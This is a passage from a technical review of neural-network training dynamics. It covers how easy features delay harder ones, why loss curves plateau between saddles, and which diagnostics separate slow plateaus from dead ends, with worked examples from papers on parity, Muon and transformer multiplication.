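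Network size also matters. Qiu and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that a hidden unit committed to the easy feature receives no gradient from the inputs of the core feature. Such units stay committed to the easy feature, so a small network may have too few others to learn the core feature at all. This risk is inferred from the theory and was not observed in their main experiment, where 100 units were enough.

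### Blocked, weakened or delayed

Shah and colleagues' networks missed perfectly predictive features when an easy feature was right 95% of the time, but Qiu and colleagues' network learned its core feature when the easy one was right 99% of the time. The results probably differ because of what happened to the examples the easy feature got wrong.

In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, an ideal predictor that used only the simple coordinate would be right with near certainty on 90% of the examples and have an error of 0.5 on the other 10%. Its average error would be 0.05, a tenth of the starting value, so the complex features should still have had some gradient. But the networks classified 98 to almost 100% of their training examples correctly and only about 95% of the test examples. They had fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not generalize, presumably by memorizing them one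 at a time. Once a network has memorized an exception, that example contributes little to any gradient, so it no longer pushes the network to learn the complex features.

In the main experiment by Qiu and colleagues, memorizing examples would not have reduced the network's loss on later ones, because each example appeared only once and new exceptions kept arriving. This fits the finding in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks switch from one feature to another as the training set grows. This explanation is still an inference, because the two experiments also used different features and networks, and neither varied only the number of exceptions.

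If the easy feature is imperfect, the harder one is mainly delayed, provided the network keeps receiving new exceptions, has the capacity to learn both features, and trains for long enough. The harder feature may stay weak or never develop if the training set is fixed and the network can memorize the few exceptions. A set of 4,900 images, the number Hermann and Lampinen used, would contain only 49 exceptions at p = 0.99.

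When an easy feature predicts the labels perfectly, the gradient for the harder one may be exactly zero, as with hinge loss or squared error, or it may keep shrinking indefinitely, as with cross-entropy. The experiments with crescents and paired images suggest that the practical result is usually the same in both cases, and that common regularizers do not change it. Weight decay can weaken a harder feature even at the optimum, though the proof covers only linearized networks.

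Whether an easy feature delays the learning of a harder one or blocks it also depends on the length of the training run. At p = 0.999, the gradient for the harder feature falls to about 1/250 of its starting value. A network might still learn the feature with unlimited fresh data, but if that takes anywhere near 250 times as long, few training runs would last long enough.

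## Why the loss goes flat between one feature and the next

A network can be slow to learn a feature even when no easier feature has already lowered the error on the examples it needs. The loss drops, stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops again. It stays flat because the weights that will carry the next feature start out tiny, and gradient descent changes tiny weights slowly.

### Two directions in a linear network

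Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. The correct outputs are y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 0.5x₂. The network has one hidden layer with no nonlinearity, so it can only learn linear functions, and its initial weights have a size of about ε = 0.0001.

The network has two directions to learn, one from x₁ to y₁ and one from x₂ to y₂. The strength of a direction, s, is a singular value of the matrix that records how each output varies with each input. Here s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.5. Along each direction, the network multiplies the input by a first-layer weight a and a second-layer weight b, which change at the rates

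da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

where t is training time, the number of steps times the learning rate. While ab is tiny, each weight grows at about s times the size of the other, so both grow like e^(st).

1. The weights of the first direction must grow 10,000-fold to reach order 1. This takes until t = ln(10,000), or about 9.2.
2. In the same time, the weights of the second direction grow by a factor of e^(0.5 × 9.2), which is 100. They go from 0.0001 to 0.01.
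3. The output depends on the product ab. For the second direction this is now 0.0001, when it should be 0.5.

In general, when the first direction reaches order 1, the weights of the second are of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.0001 and s₂/s₁ = 0.5, this is 0.01, the value in step 2.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, derive the whole curve for networks of this kind, assuming that the starting weights already line up with the directions:

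ab = s / (1 + (s/ε² − 1)·e^(−2st)).

The loss, taken as half the squared error, starts at 0.625 and falls to about 0.125 around t = 9, as the network learns the first direction. The second direction reaches half its target only at about t = 17.7. In between, the weights pass close to a saddle point, where the network has fully learned the first direction and the weights of the second are zero. Moving from near one saddle point to near the next in this way is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

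Gradient starvation doesn't contribute to this delay, because the two directions have separate equations. The second would take just as long to learn if the first didn't exist.

A much weaker third direction, with s = 0.05, would reach half its target at about t = 154. Until then it would add only 0.00125 to the loss, or 0.2% of the starting value. The weakest directions therefore take longest to learn and change the loss least, so a training curve can look finished long before the network has learned them. Smaller starting weights lengthen all these times, but only logarithmically, so reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ roughly doubles them.

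### Narrow networks inside wide ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture beyond linear networks. It treats a layer as a sum of similar units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image) or attention heads (the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text).

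Zhang and colleagues' first theorem explains where the saddles come from. When a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution, we can add a second unit with the same input weights and split the original output weight between the two, for example 30% and 70%, without changing the network's output. Every gradient in the wider network is then equal or proportional to one that was already zero, so the narrow network's solution is also a stationary point of the wider network, even if it fits the data badly. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero has the same effect in many architectures. These stationary points can be saddles or local minima. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite shows that they are always saddles in deep linear networks and usually in other architectures.

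Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. Such weight settings form an invariant manifold, meaning that a run that starts on it never leaves. A second theorem shows that a suitable small push from a saddle with one effective unit moves the weights onto the manifold for two effective units. Training then follows this manifold until it reaches a stationary point of a two-unit network.

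In this sense, a function is "simple" if it needs few effective units. In a linear network, the number of effective units is the rank, or the number of independent directions the network has learned. In a network of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if positive and zero otherwise, it corresponds to the number of kinks where the function changes slope. In other architectures, it is the number of kernels or attention heads in use.

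Zhang and colleagues prove that the stationary points and manifolds exist in deep networks as well as shallow ones. They also prove the ε^(1−s₂/s₁) gap, but only for simplified equations that hold while the weights are small. For two-layer networks, they give a heuristic argument, supported by simulations, that ordinary training then follows the manifolds from saddle to saddle.

For some architectures, the gap between stages comes from the starting weights rather than the data. In a simplified attention layer, each head's growth roughly follows dv/dt = v², so a head that starts slightly ahead pulls away from the others. If one head starts at 0.0001 and another at 0.00008, the second has only reached 0.0004 when the first reaches 1. The first head takes until about t = 10,000 to get there, compared with 9.2 for the linear network, because the wait from a starting value ε is proportional to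 1/ε in the attention layer and to log(1/ε) in the linear network.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which the simulations confirmed. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in the attention layer because the largest starting values were then closer together, but adding units to the linear network made little difference. Giving all directions equal strength removed all but the first plateau in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention layer.

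Large starting weights can remove the stages. If they are random and similar in size in every direction, the run almost certainly starts far from any manifold with few effective units, and the loss falls smoothly. Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus shortened gradually as they increased the starting scale. At intermediate scales the plateaus were faint, but the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. When the large starting weights had low rank, however, the run began near such a manifold and still went through stages, though without the initial plateau.

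Some networks with small starting weights do not learn in stages. A linear network with a single output needs only one effective unit, so training passes no intermediate saddles. Tanh networks begin like linear networks, with all their weights growing along one direction. But those weights do not lie on an invariant manifold of a tanh network, so nothing guides training to the next saddle.

### How far the next feature is from the last

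In linear networks, how long the network takes to learn a feature depends on the feature's strength. For products of inputs, such as the parity and staircase functions described earlier, it depends on how many new inputs the network must discover at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) call this number the leap in *SGD learning on neural networks*.

When the correct output is written as a sum of products of inputs that are each +1 or −1, each term adds some number of inputs that no earlier term contained. The leap is the largest of these numbers, with the terms ordered to make it as small as possible. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms add one, two and four new inputs, so the leap is 4.

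Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network with d inputs needs about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps of SGD to learn such a function. Each step computes a gradient over d inputs, so the total computation is about d^max(leap, 2). The table gives both figures for 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Correct output | Leap | Steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10² | 10⁴ |
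| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 10² | 10⁴ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

The training needed rises so steeply with the length of the product because longer products start with a weaker signal, as the parities in the previous section did. With d inputs, the correlation between the initial gradient and a product of k of them is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 100, it is of order 0.1 for a product of two inputs and 0.001 for a product of four.

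In the third row of the table, learning x₁ removes half of the squared error. The loss then stays at that level for about 10,000 steps while the network finds the other three inputs. A run that ended after 1,000 steps would probably have learned only x₁, and its loss curve would have been flat for most of its length.

An easy term can speed up the learning of a harder one that contains the same inputs, as in a staircase function. Adding the term x₁x₂ to x₁x₂x₃x₄ lowers the leap from 4 to 2 and the number of steps from about a million to about a hundred.

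The conjecture goes well beyond what Abbe and colleagues prove. Their proof covers a particular family of functions and two-layer networks with smooth units and normally distributed inputs. It also assumes a modified SGD that trains the layers one after the other. They prove the sequence of saddles only for leaps that grow as training proceeds. To test ordinary SGD, they trained both layers of a 300-unit network together on a function of 100 inputs whose successive terms added one, four, four and five new inputs. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new drop in the loss.

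The step counts also assume new examples at every step, so they count training examples as well as steps. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a program that reuses its examples needs only about d^max(leap/2, 1) examples. For a leap of 3 with 100 inputs, that would be 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

### Whether every plateau ends

If the conjecture is right, SGD can learn almost any function of this kind in finite time, but that time may be impractically long. With 100 inputs, a leap of 10 would take about 10¹⁸ steps. There are also proofs that infinitely wide two-layer networks reach a global minimum, the lowest loss possible, but these proofs require either smooth units or an infinite dataset.

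Without those requirements, a network can get stuck permanently. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves this for ReLU networks trained on three points. Inputs of −0.95, 0 and 0.95 with labels of 1, 0.1 and 1 satisfy the proof's conditions. Two ReLU units are enough to fit these points exactly, but a network of any width that starts from small enough weights ends up fitting the best straight line instead. Here that line is a constant 0.7, which leaves a loss of 0.09.

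The cause is a process called early alignment, in which small weights change direction much faster than they change size.

1. At the start, the hidden units point in all directions, and different units respond to different points. Each unit with a positive output weight that responds to at least one point then turns towards the same direction, until it responds to all three.
2. A ReLU unit is linear wherever it is active, so these units now act together as one linear unit. They grow until they reach the best straight line.
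3. A unit with a positive output weight that responded only to the right-hand point could still lower the loss, but there are none left. The units with negative output weights are still tiny, and the loss would rise if they grew.

Units that responded to none of the points at the start receive no gradient, so they never change and cannot help either. Boursier and Flammarion also trained a network on three similar points, and it was still fitting the straight line after two million steps.

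The proof applies only to regression with squared error and infinitely small steps, and it requires each unit's output weight to start at least as large as its input weights taken together. If the input weights start larger, some output weights change sign during alignment, and the network fits all three points. But the researchers found another dataset on which such a network still got stuck, with the equivalent of five units on a problem that required eight. They expect the same failure to occur in classification, but that remains an open question.

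The network usually ends at a local minimum in the three-point example. It can end at a saddle if each unit's output weight starts exactly equal in size to its input weights, because some units may then shrink to zero. The first section showed that random starting points almost never lead to certain saddles, but that result does not rule out local minima.

Larger starting weights would avoid the problem. As Boursier and Flammarion explain, networks that start from very large weights provably reach a global minimum but, like the linearized networks of the previous section, they do not learn new features, which can make them worse on new data. An intermediate scale may be the best compromise, although it is harder to analyse than either extreme.

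Failing to reach the global minimum can also be an advantage. In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, the same two researchers study data in which the true relationship is linear and the labels contain noise. They prove that, with more than about d³ log d examples, where d is the input dimension, a ReLU network of any width settles close to the best linear fit and never fits the noise. The theorem requires the inputs to avoid certain directions, but experiments without this restriction gave similar results. With five input dimensions and 10,000 hidden units, networks began to settle near the linear fit at about 3,000 examples. Networks trained on fewer examples fitted every label and had a much higher test loss.

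Early alignment therefore stops a network from fitting certain details, whether they are real or noise. If the dip in the middle of the three points is a labelling error, the straight line is the better answer. The training loss is the same if the dip is part of the true pattern, but then the network has missed a feature that further training will not recover.

### An optimizer that avoids the saddles

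If plateaus arise because weak directions grow slowly, one remedy is to make all directions grow at the same speed. Muon, an optimizer used to train language models such as DeepSeek-V4, does roughly this. It collects the gradients for a layer into a matrix, splits the matrix into directions by singular value decomposition, and sets all nonzero singular values to 1. A weak direction then receives as large an update as a strong one. In practice, Muon approximates this calculation and averages gradients over several steps.

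Dragutinović and colleagues analyse an idealized version of the optimizer, with an exact decomposition and no averaging. In a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs and starting weights near zero, the product ab for each direction grows as t² until it reaches its target s, then stops. The time to learn a direction is therefore proportional to √s. Directions of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.05 take times in the ratio 1 : 0.71 : 0.22, so the weakest finishes first, whereas under gradient descent it finishes last. The idealized optimizer avoids the saddles, so the loss has no plateaus.

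Dragutinović and colleagues trained small image networks on handwritten digits to see how this affects which feature they learn. They added to each training image one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit. Both the digit's shape and the pixel's position predicted the label perfectly, but only the shape was meant to matter. They then tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

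The network trained with SGD relied on the shape for longer than the one trained with Muon, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. When the pixel and the shape conflicted, the SGD network mostly followed the shape by the end of training, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. Training for 100 epochs instead of 10 didn't change which one the SGD network followed. But when the pixel was brighter, Muon did better than SGD.

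A plausible explanation is that SGD learns the stronger feature first, and the pixel's brightness determines whether that is the pixel or the shape. A faint pixel is a weak direction, so SGD learns it slowly, which protects the network from it. A bright pixel is a strong direction, and SGD then learns the shape slowly instead. Muon learns both at similar speeds, which helps when the pixel is bright and hurts when it is faint. This fits what Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found, that networks favour features with a larger amplitude.

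One weakness of the comparison is that it uses each network's best accuracy on images without the pixel. To stop training at that peak, a developer would need such images and would have to know that the pixel was misleading. A linear readout could also recover both features from the last hidden layer of both networks throughout training. Both networks therefore learned both features, but the optimizers differed in how much they made the networks rely on each one.

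When Dragutinović and colleagues left the pixel out of 5% or 10% of the training images, the best accuracy on images without it improved greatly, to almost perfect for both optimizers. On conflicting images, SGD still did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

In another experiment, the network could either find a shared rule or memorize separate cases, and the features did not conflict. A linear network had to translate four items from seven input formats into seven output formats, but it saw only 14 of the 49 possible pairings during training. Networks trained with SGD handled all 49, while those trained with the idealized Muon handled only the pairings they had seen. Both reached almost zero training loss, so the difference did not show up in the loss curve.

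The researchers found a similar contrast in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to count around a ring of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but after training with Muon it could not. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy, normalized the signals between layers or added ordinary hidden layers between the attention layers. Large language models normally use all three, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

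## How to tell a slow plateau from a dead end

A flat loss curve looks much the same whether a network is slowly learning its next feature or has stopped learning for good. To tell the two apart, researchers measure quantities such as the loss on each part of the output, the curvature around the current weights, or the effect of changing the input or the training. These measurements are easiest to interpret on tasks where the plateau's loss can be calculated in advance.

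### A plateau at a known height

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) introduces a task in which each input is a six-character string followed by a two-character selector. Every string has K possible answers, and the selector determines which one is correct. A network that has learned each string's possible answers but ignores the selector can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/K, so its cross-entropy loss is log K, or about 3.0 when K is 20. A network that also uses the selector can reach a loss of zero.

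Sahasrabudhe trained small transformers, with about 600,000 weights, on 3,000 to 36,000 such examples. The loss fell to within a few per cent of log K in a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to several thousand more, and then dropped to nearly zero. The height of the plateau shows that the network had learned which answers go with each string but not yet how to use the selector.

The plateau's length depended on the number of training examples. When that number was fixed, K made no difference, so the plateau's height can't be used to predict how long it will last. With 10,000 examples, the loss took about 1,600 steps to fall below half of log K, whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it took about 3,950. Over the full range, the number of steps grew as the number of examples to the power 1.19, so doubling the dataset multiplied it by about 2.3. Sahasrabudhe suggests that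 the network has to learn to apply the selector to every pair of string and answer, but has no explanation for why the number of steps grows faster than the number of pairs.

The drop came for almost all strings together. Halfway through the wait, the network was not above 80% accuracy on any of 200 sampled strings. By one and a half times the wait, it was above 80% on 99% of them when K was 10 and on 87% when K was 20. This suggests that the network learns a shared mechanism for reading the selector rather than learning the strings one by one.

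A shuffle test shows when this mechanism starts to form. It compares the loss on a batch before and after randomly swapping the selectors among the examples. If the network ignores the selector, the two losses are equal. On average, the gap passed 0.1 about halfway through the wait before the loss dropped. In one case with 20 answers, the gap passed 0.1 at around step 2,750, and the loss dropped at around step 8,700.

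Part of this lead comes from the choice of thresholds. A gap of 0.1 is only about 3% of log 20, while the wait ends when the loss has fallen by half. In a network that has just begun to favour the correct answer, the ordinary loss would have fallen by almost 0.1 when the gap reached 0.1. The early progress may therefore be present in the loss curve but small enough to miss.

Sahasrabudhe also measured the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. At a stationary point, negative curvature in any direction indicates a saddle. With 20 answers, the largest curvature during the plateau was about 2.8 and the most negative was about −0.005. After the drop, the lowest curvature was slightly positive, about 0.0001, as expected at a minimum.

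A value so close to zero should be read with some caution. The two figures above differ by a factor of 560, but the average factor across all the plateau's checkpoints was about 12,000, so the negative curvature must have been much weaker at some of them. But the sign stayed the same when Sahasrabudhe repeated the calculation with different batch sizes and numbers of iterations.

Even a reliable curvature value would not predict how long the plateau lasts. With plain gradient descent at the runs' learning rate of 0.001, a small displacement in a direction of curvature −0.005 would take 1/(0.001 × 0.005), or 200,000, steps to grow by a factor of e. The runs escaped within a few thousand steps, presumably because their optimizer rescales the step for each weight and the curvature changes along the way.

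Raising the learning rate lengthened the plateau from 2,100 steps at 0.0003 to 7,550 steps at 0.002, and at 0.005 the run did not converge. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to random differences between batches, which keep pushing the weights back towards the solution that ignores the selector. On this view the plateau is unlikely to be a local minimum, because noise should help a run escape from one. But the learning rate changes the size of the steps as well as the noise, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. Changing the batch size gave a weaker result. Batches of 32 needed 1.8 times as many examples as batches of 128, but batches of 512, which are the least noisy, also needed more than batches of 128, by a factor of 1.25.

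Most of these results come from a single run per setting, with random seed 42. Sahasrabudhe ran nine settings with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of the wait ranged from 22% to 71% of its mean. These repeated runs support the effect of dataset size but only partly support the effect of the learning rate. With 20,000 examples, raising the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.003 lengthened the average wait from 5,750 to 30,300 steps, but with 5,000 examples, raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 did not lengthen the wait.

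### Progress that barely changes the loss

The shuffle test worked because Sahasrabudhe knew which part of the input mattered. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies the plateau that occurs when a network learns a parity, the product of a hidden subset of its inputs. The error stays close to chance for most of the run, then falls rapidly to zero.

Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished almost immediately, as some would if SGD were searching at random for the right subset of inputs. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights, and runs that shared a start but were trained on different batches took similar times. With 10 to 30 inputs and subsets of two to four, all 15 of their main network designs found the subset within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials, at the best learning rate for each case.

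The network may instead be making steady progress that the error doesn't reflect. From the first step, the average gradient is larger on the inputs in the subset than on the rest. In a two-layer ReLU network with n inputs, a subset of even size k and starting weights of +1 or −1, it is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large, or nine times for 31 inputs and a subset of four. The weights on those inputs can therefore grow faster than the others long before the network's answers improve.

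The answers improve late because a parity depends on all its inputs at once. If a network's output is the product of four factors and each has reached 30% of its final value, the output is only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of its final value. Barak and colleagues prove that an idealized network of this kind, trained in infinitely small steps, spends almost all the time before convergence with an error of at least 49%, when guessing would give 50%.

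The training step size can also hide progress. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) trained networks to imitate a small, fixed teacher network, using the idealized version of Muon described in the previous section. Muon's step length does not depend on gradient size, so the weights could not settle, and the loss alternated between two values for thousands of steps. In several runs, the average of these two values stayed flat or rose while the network became sensitive to the same input directions as the teacher.

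To check whether the network had learned something useful, Kumar kept only the main directions it had learned and refitted its output weights. In the six clearest cases, this reduced the loss to between a fifth and an eleventh of its average during the plateau. The network had learned more than its loss reflected, and training longer with the same step size might not have revealed this. In deep networks, though, the effect was sensitive to momentum and to the approximation that practical versions of Muon use, so it may be uncommon outside such experiments.

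### What forms inside a transformer during a plateau

When small transformers are trained on arithmetic and similar tasks, the loss often plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly, a pattern called abrupt learning. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied it by training a network to read 16 numbers, copy the first one, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Every batch contained new examples, so the network could not succeed by memorizing them.

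The network soon learned to copy the first number, which is the easiest part, but the rest of its output was poor and repetitive. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one, and its internal activations at different output positions were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The untrained network showed neither pattern, so training had produced both.

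Meanwhile, the network was learning which positions to attend to. Attention scores determine how much each position in a transformer draws on every other position, and in this task each sum should draw on the two numbers it adds. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8 over the run. It was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

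To test whether slow attention learning caused the plateau, researchers changed the attention scores during training. Multiplying the scores at the correct positions by ten made the network learn faster and reduced repetition in its output. Multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. The researchers also took the attention and input-embedding weights from a finished run, froze them in a new network, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The new network had no significant plateau.

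To check whether any head start would shorten training, Gopalani and Hu repeated the last test with other parts of the finished network. Fixing the feed-forward layers at their final values left a long plateau, and so did fixing the embeddings and output layer. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck in this task. They also found repetitive output and near-parallel activations early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with public checkpoints, but they ran the interventions only on small networks.

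Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at the loss on each output separately. In one of their tasks, each of 16 output bits was the parity of three of the 16 input bits. The total loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops, and each drop occurred when the network learned another output bit. Around one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads shifted from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the inputs for that bit.

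Their other task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours'. With 512 cells in the row, no network made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores at the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps. The networks could therefore learn the rule once their attention was directed to the right cells. Because the intervention supplied that direction, it doesn't show whether the networks would have found those cells unaided in a longer run.

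Baherwani and colleagues trained networks for 10,000 steps on parity tasks with 32 inputs and described most of the tasks as unlearnable. For parities of only a few inputs, the runs may have been too short. Barak and colleagues' networks learned parities of three or four out of 30 inputs within 100,000 steps, although they learned one parity at a time. For a parity of 16 inputs, "unlearnable" is fair in practice, because if the number of steps grows as n^k, where n is the total number of inputs and k is the number in the parity, training would take about 32¹⁶, or 10²⁴, steps.

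Whether a plateau ends within a run can also depend on chance. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models of five sizes, each trained from ten different random starts, could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights learned to do this. Some of the smaller ones had not learned it by the end of training, at step 143,000, although others of the same size had. One flat run is therefore poor evidence about what another run of the same network would do. In models that did learn, copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the ability into the checkpoint before it recovered most of the difference between the two.

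### A plateau that did not end

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. They call the ordinary version of this training "standard fine-tuning", although the network started from random weights. The training set had 80,800 examples, with each number written starting from its ones digit. The product has eight digits, from c₀ (the ones) to c₇ (the leading digit).

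Long multiplication shows why some digits are harder than others. To get digit k, one adds all the products of two input digits whose positions sum to k, adds the carry from the digit before, and keeps the last digit of the result. For 12 × 34:

1. The ones digit comes from 2 × 4 = 8, so c₀ is 8 with nothing to carry.
2. The tens digit comes from 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so c₁ is 0 and the carry is 1.
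3. The hundreds digit comes from 1 × 3 plus the carry, so c₂ is 4, and the product is 408.

With four-digit numbers, c₀ needs only one product, while c₃ needs the sum of four products and a carry that depends on six others. The leading digit, c₇, is easier than its position suggests, because one can usually estimate it from the first digits of the two numbers.

The losses on c₀, c₁ and c₇ fell to nearly zero almost at once, and the network later learned c₂, but it never mastered c₃ to c₆. Its loss stopped improving after 13 epochs and was no better after 60. By then the network got the whole product right about 1% of the time, even on its training examples, so it hadn't memorized them either. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads also failed.

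The network had partly learned the middle digits. It got about 81% of individual digits right. If this figure covers the eight digits of the product, the network got at least 62% of the four middle digits right on average, even if it always got the other four right. Random guessing would get 10% right. This partial solution is harder to describe than Sahasrabudhe's plateau because no simple calculation gives its loss.

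Bai and colleagues got the same small architecture to succeed with a curriculum called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, each training example had the steps of the long multiplication written out between the question and the answer. After every epoch they removed eight more symbols from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then got all 1,000 held-out products right.

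They also tested whether each network used the input digits it needed, by changing one digit and measuring the effect on every output digit, much as in the shuffle test. The middle outputs of the network with ordinary training did not respond properly to some of the earlier input digits, while those of the network trained with the curriculum did. A linear readout also recovered the running sum for each digit, including the carry, much more accurately from the curriculum-trained network's activations.

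Bai and colleagues therefore tried another remedy. They added an auxiliary loss (an extra term in the training objective) that trained two attention heads to predict the running sum at each digit. The network reached 99% accuracy with no written working. It learned the outer digits first, as before, and then worked inwards, finishing with c₅.

The two successes rule out some explanations for the failure. The architecture was large enough to compute the product, and 80,800 multiplication problems were enough to learn from when the training also supplied intermediate results. The ordinary loss was also compatible with a good solution, because by the end of the curriculum the network was training on the same questions and answers as the ordinary network and was still fully accurate.

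### Whether it was a local optimum

Bai and colleagues infer from the plateau that the ordinary network "gets stuck in a local optimum", meaning a local minimum of the loss. They did not test this directly.

The main evidence is a record of the loss and gradient for each digit. Once the network had learned the outer digits, their gradients fell to nearly zero, while the middle digits still had gradients but did not improve. A local minimum could produce this record, because the gradients from the four middle digits could cancel out, and gradients measured on small batches rarely vanish even at a minimum. But a network near a saddle, or on a very gentle slope, could produce it too.

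If the norm of the gradient over the whole training set is clearly above zero, the weights are not at a stationary point. If it is close to zero, the curvature can help distinguish a minimum from a saddle. Restarting with a shrinking learning rate, as Boursier and Flammarion did, would show whether the steps were too large. Bai and colleagues report none of these checks.

The auxiliary loss could have worked whether the network was at a dead end or only slow, so its success doesn't show which it was. The extra term changes the loss surface, so a minimum of the ordinary loss may have a downward slope once the term is added. The term would also help a slow network by giving it a direct signal for the running sum before it could use that sum to predict digits. A more informative test would add the term to the stuck network for a short time, remove it, and see whether the ordinary loss then continued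 to fall. If it did, that would show only that a way out existed nearby, not how long ordinary training would take to find it.

The evidence shows only that this training method did not teach the middle digits in 60 epochs. That is still useful to know, because the curriculum needed only 13 epochs.

### Whether the layout makes multiplication hard

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, because the middle digits depend on information from many distant positions. Wei (2026) objects in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distance comes from how the digits are laid out. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry. The inputs become distant when they are written in a single row and the network must produce each digit of the answer in one pass.

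Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of the multiplication depended only on neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the rule for one step, and a program applied it repeatedly across the grid. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers with up to 4,096 bits when applied this way.

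This shows that multiplication does not have to involve long distances. It is weaker evidence about why the transformer failed, because Wei's network had much more help. Its grid already contained the product of every pair of digits, and it was trained on the correct results of single steps, so it never had to discover the procedure from questions and answers alone. The curriculum and the auxiliary loss helped in a similar way, by supplying intermediate results.

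The layout alone was not enough. Transformers Wei trained on the same grid learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed on larger grids when the program applied their rule repeatedly. The experiments also covered only binary numbers, which have simpler carries than decimal ones. Wei acknowledges this but argues that decimal multiplication would still be local, though it would need a more complex encoding.

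Changes to ordinary training can also help without a grid. Wei cites *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), which raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by reversing the order of the output digits, adding layers, starting with shorter numbers and balancing the training examples. Bai and colleagues' network already used the reversed order, so reversal alone was not enough. Whether a transformer gets stuck on multiplication therefore depends on the combination of layout, architecture and training, and calling the task itself a dead end for gradient descent is misleading.

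### What each diagnostic can establish

A single measurement can be misleading. One example comes from *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai, 2026), which studies a training method that sends the output error to each hidden layer through fixed random connections instead of computing the true gradient. On handwritten digits, the loss paused for several hundred steps at the level of a predictor that uses only how common each digit is, which is about 3.25 for ten equally common digits and separate yes-or-no outputs.

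Networks trained with the true gradient passed through the same level without pausing, so the level alone didn't explain the plateau. The size of the updates was also a poor guide, because they were several times larger than the true gradients would have been but pointed slightly in the wrong direction in the top hidden layer. A simple trained readout could still recover much of the information about which digit the image showed. The network eventually left the plateau, which Reddy and colleagues could partly predict from a simplified model of the process.

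The table compares the main diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Known loss floor | Which part of the task the network has probably learned, if the loss matches a calculated value | Why the loss stays at this level, or for how long |
| Loss per token | Which outputs the network has learned, and whether some still improve while the average looks flat | Whether an output that is not improving will improve later |
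| Gradient norm | That the weights are not at a stationary point, if the gradient over the full dataset is clearly above zero | Whether a small gradient means a minimum, a saddle or a gentle slope |
| Curvature | That a nearby stationary point is not a minimum, if some direction has clearly negative curvature | How long the run will take to escape, or whether it will then learn the missing feature |
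| Shuffle test | Whether the output depends on a chosen part of the input | Whether the network will start to use an input that it now ignores |
| Intervention | Which part of the learning holds up the rest, and whether the network can do the task with help | Whether the same run would have succeeded without help |

Knowing a floor is also not enough to predict where a run will pause. In another version of Sahasrabudhe's task, two selectors together determined which of 20 answers was correct. The network could have learned to use one selector first and paused at a loss below log 20, but the loss fell straight from log 20 to nearly zero.

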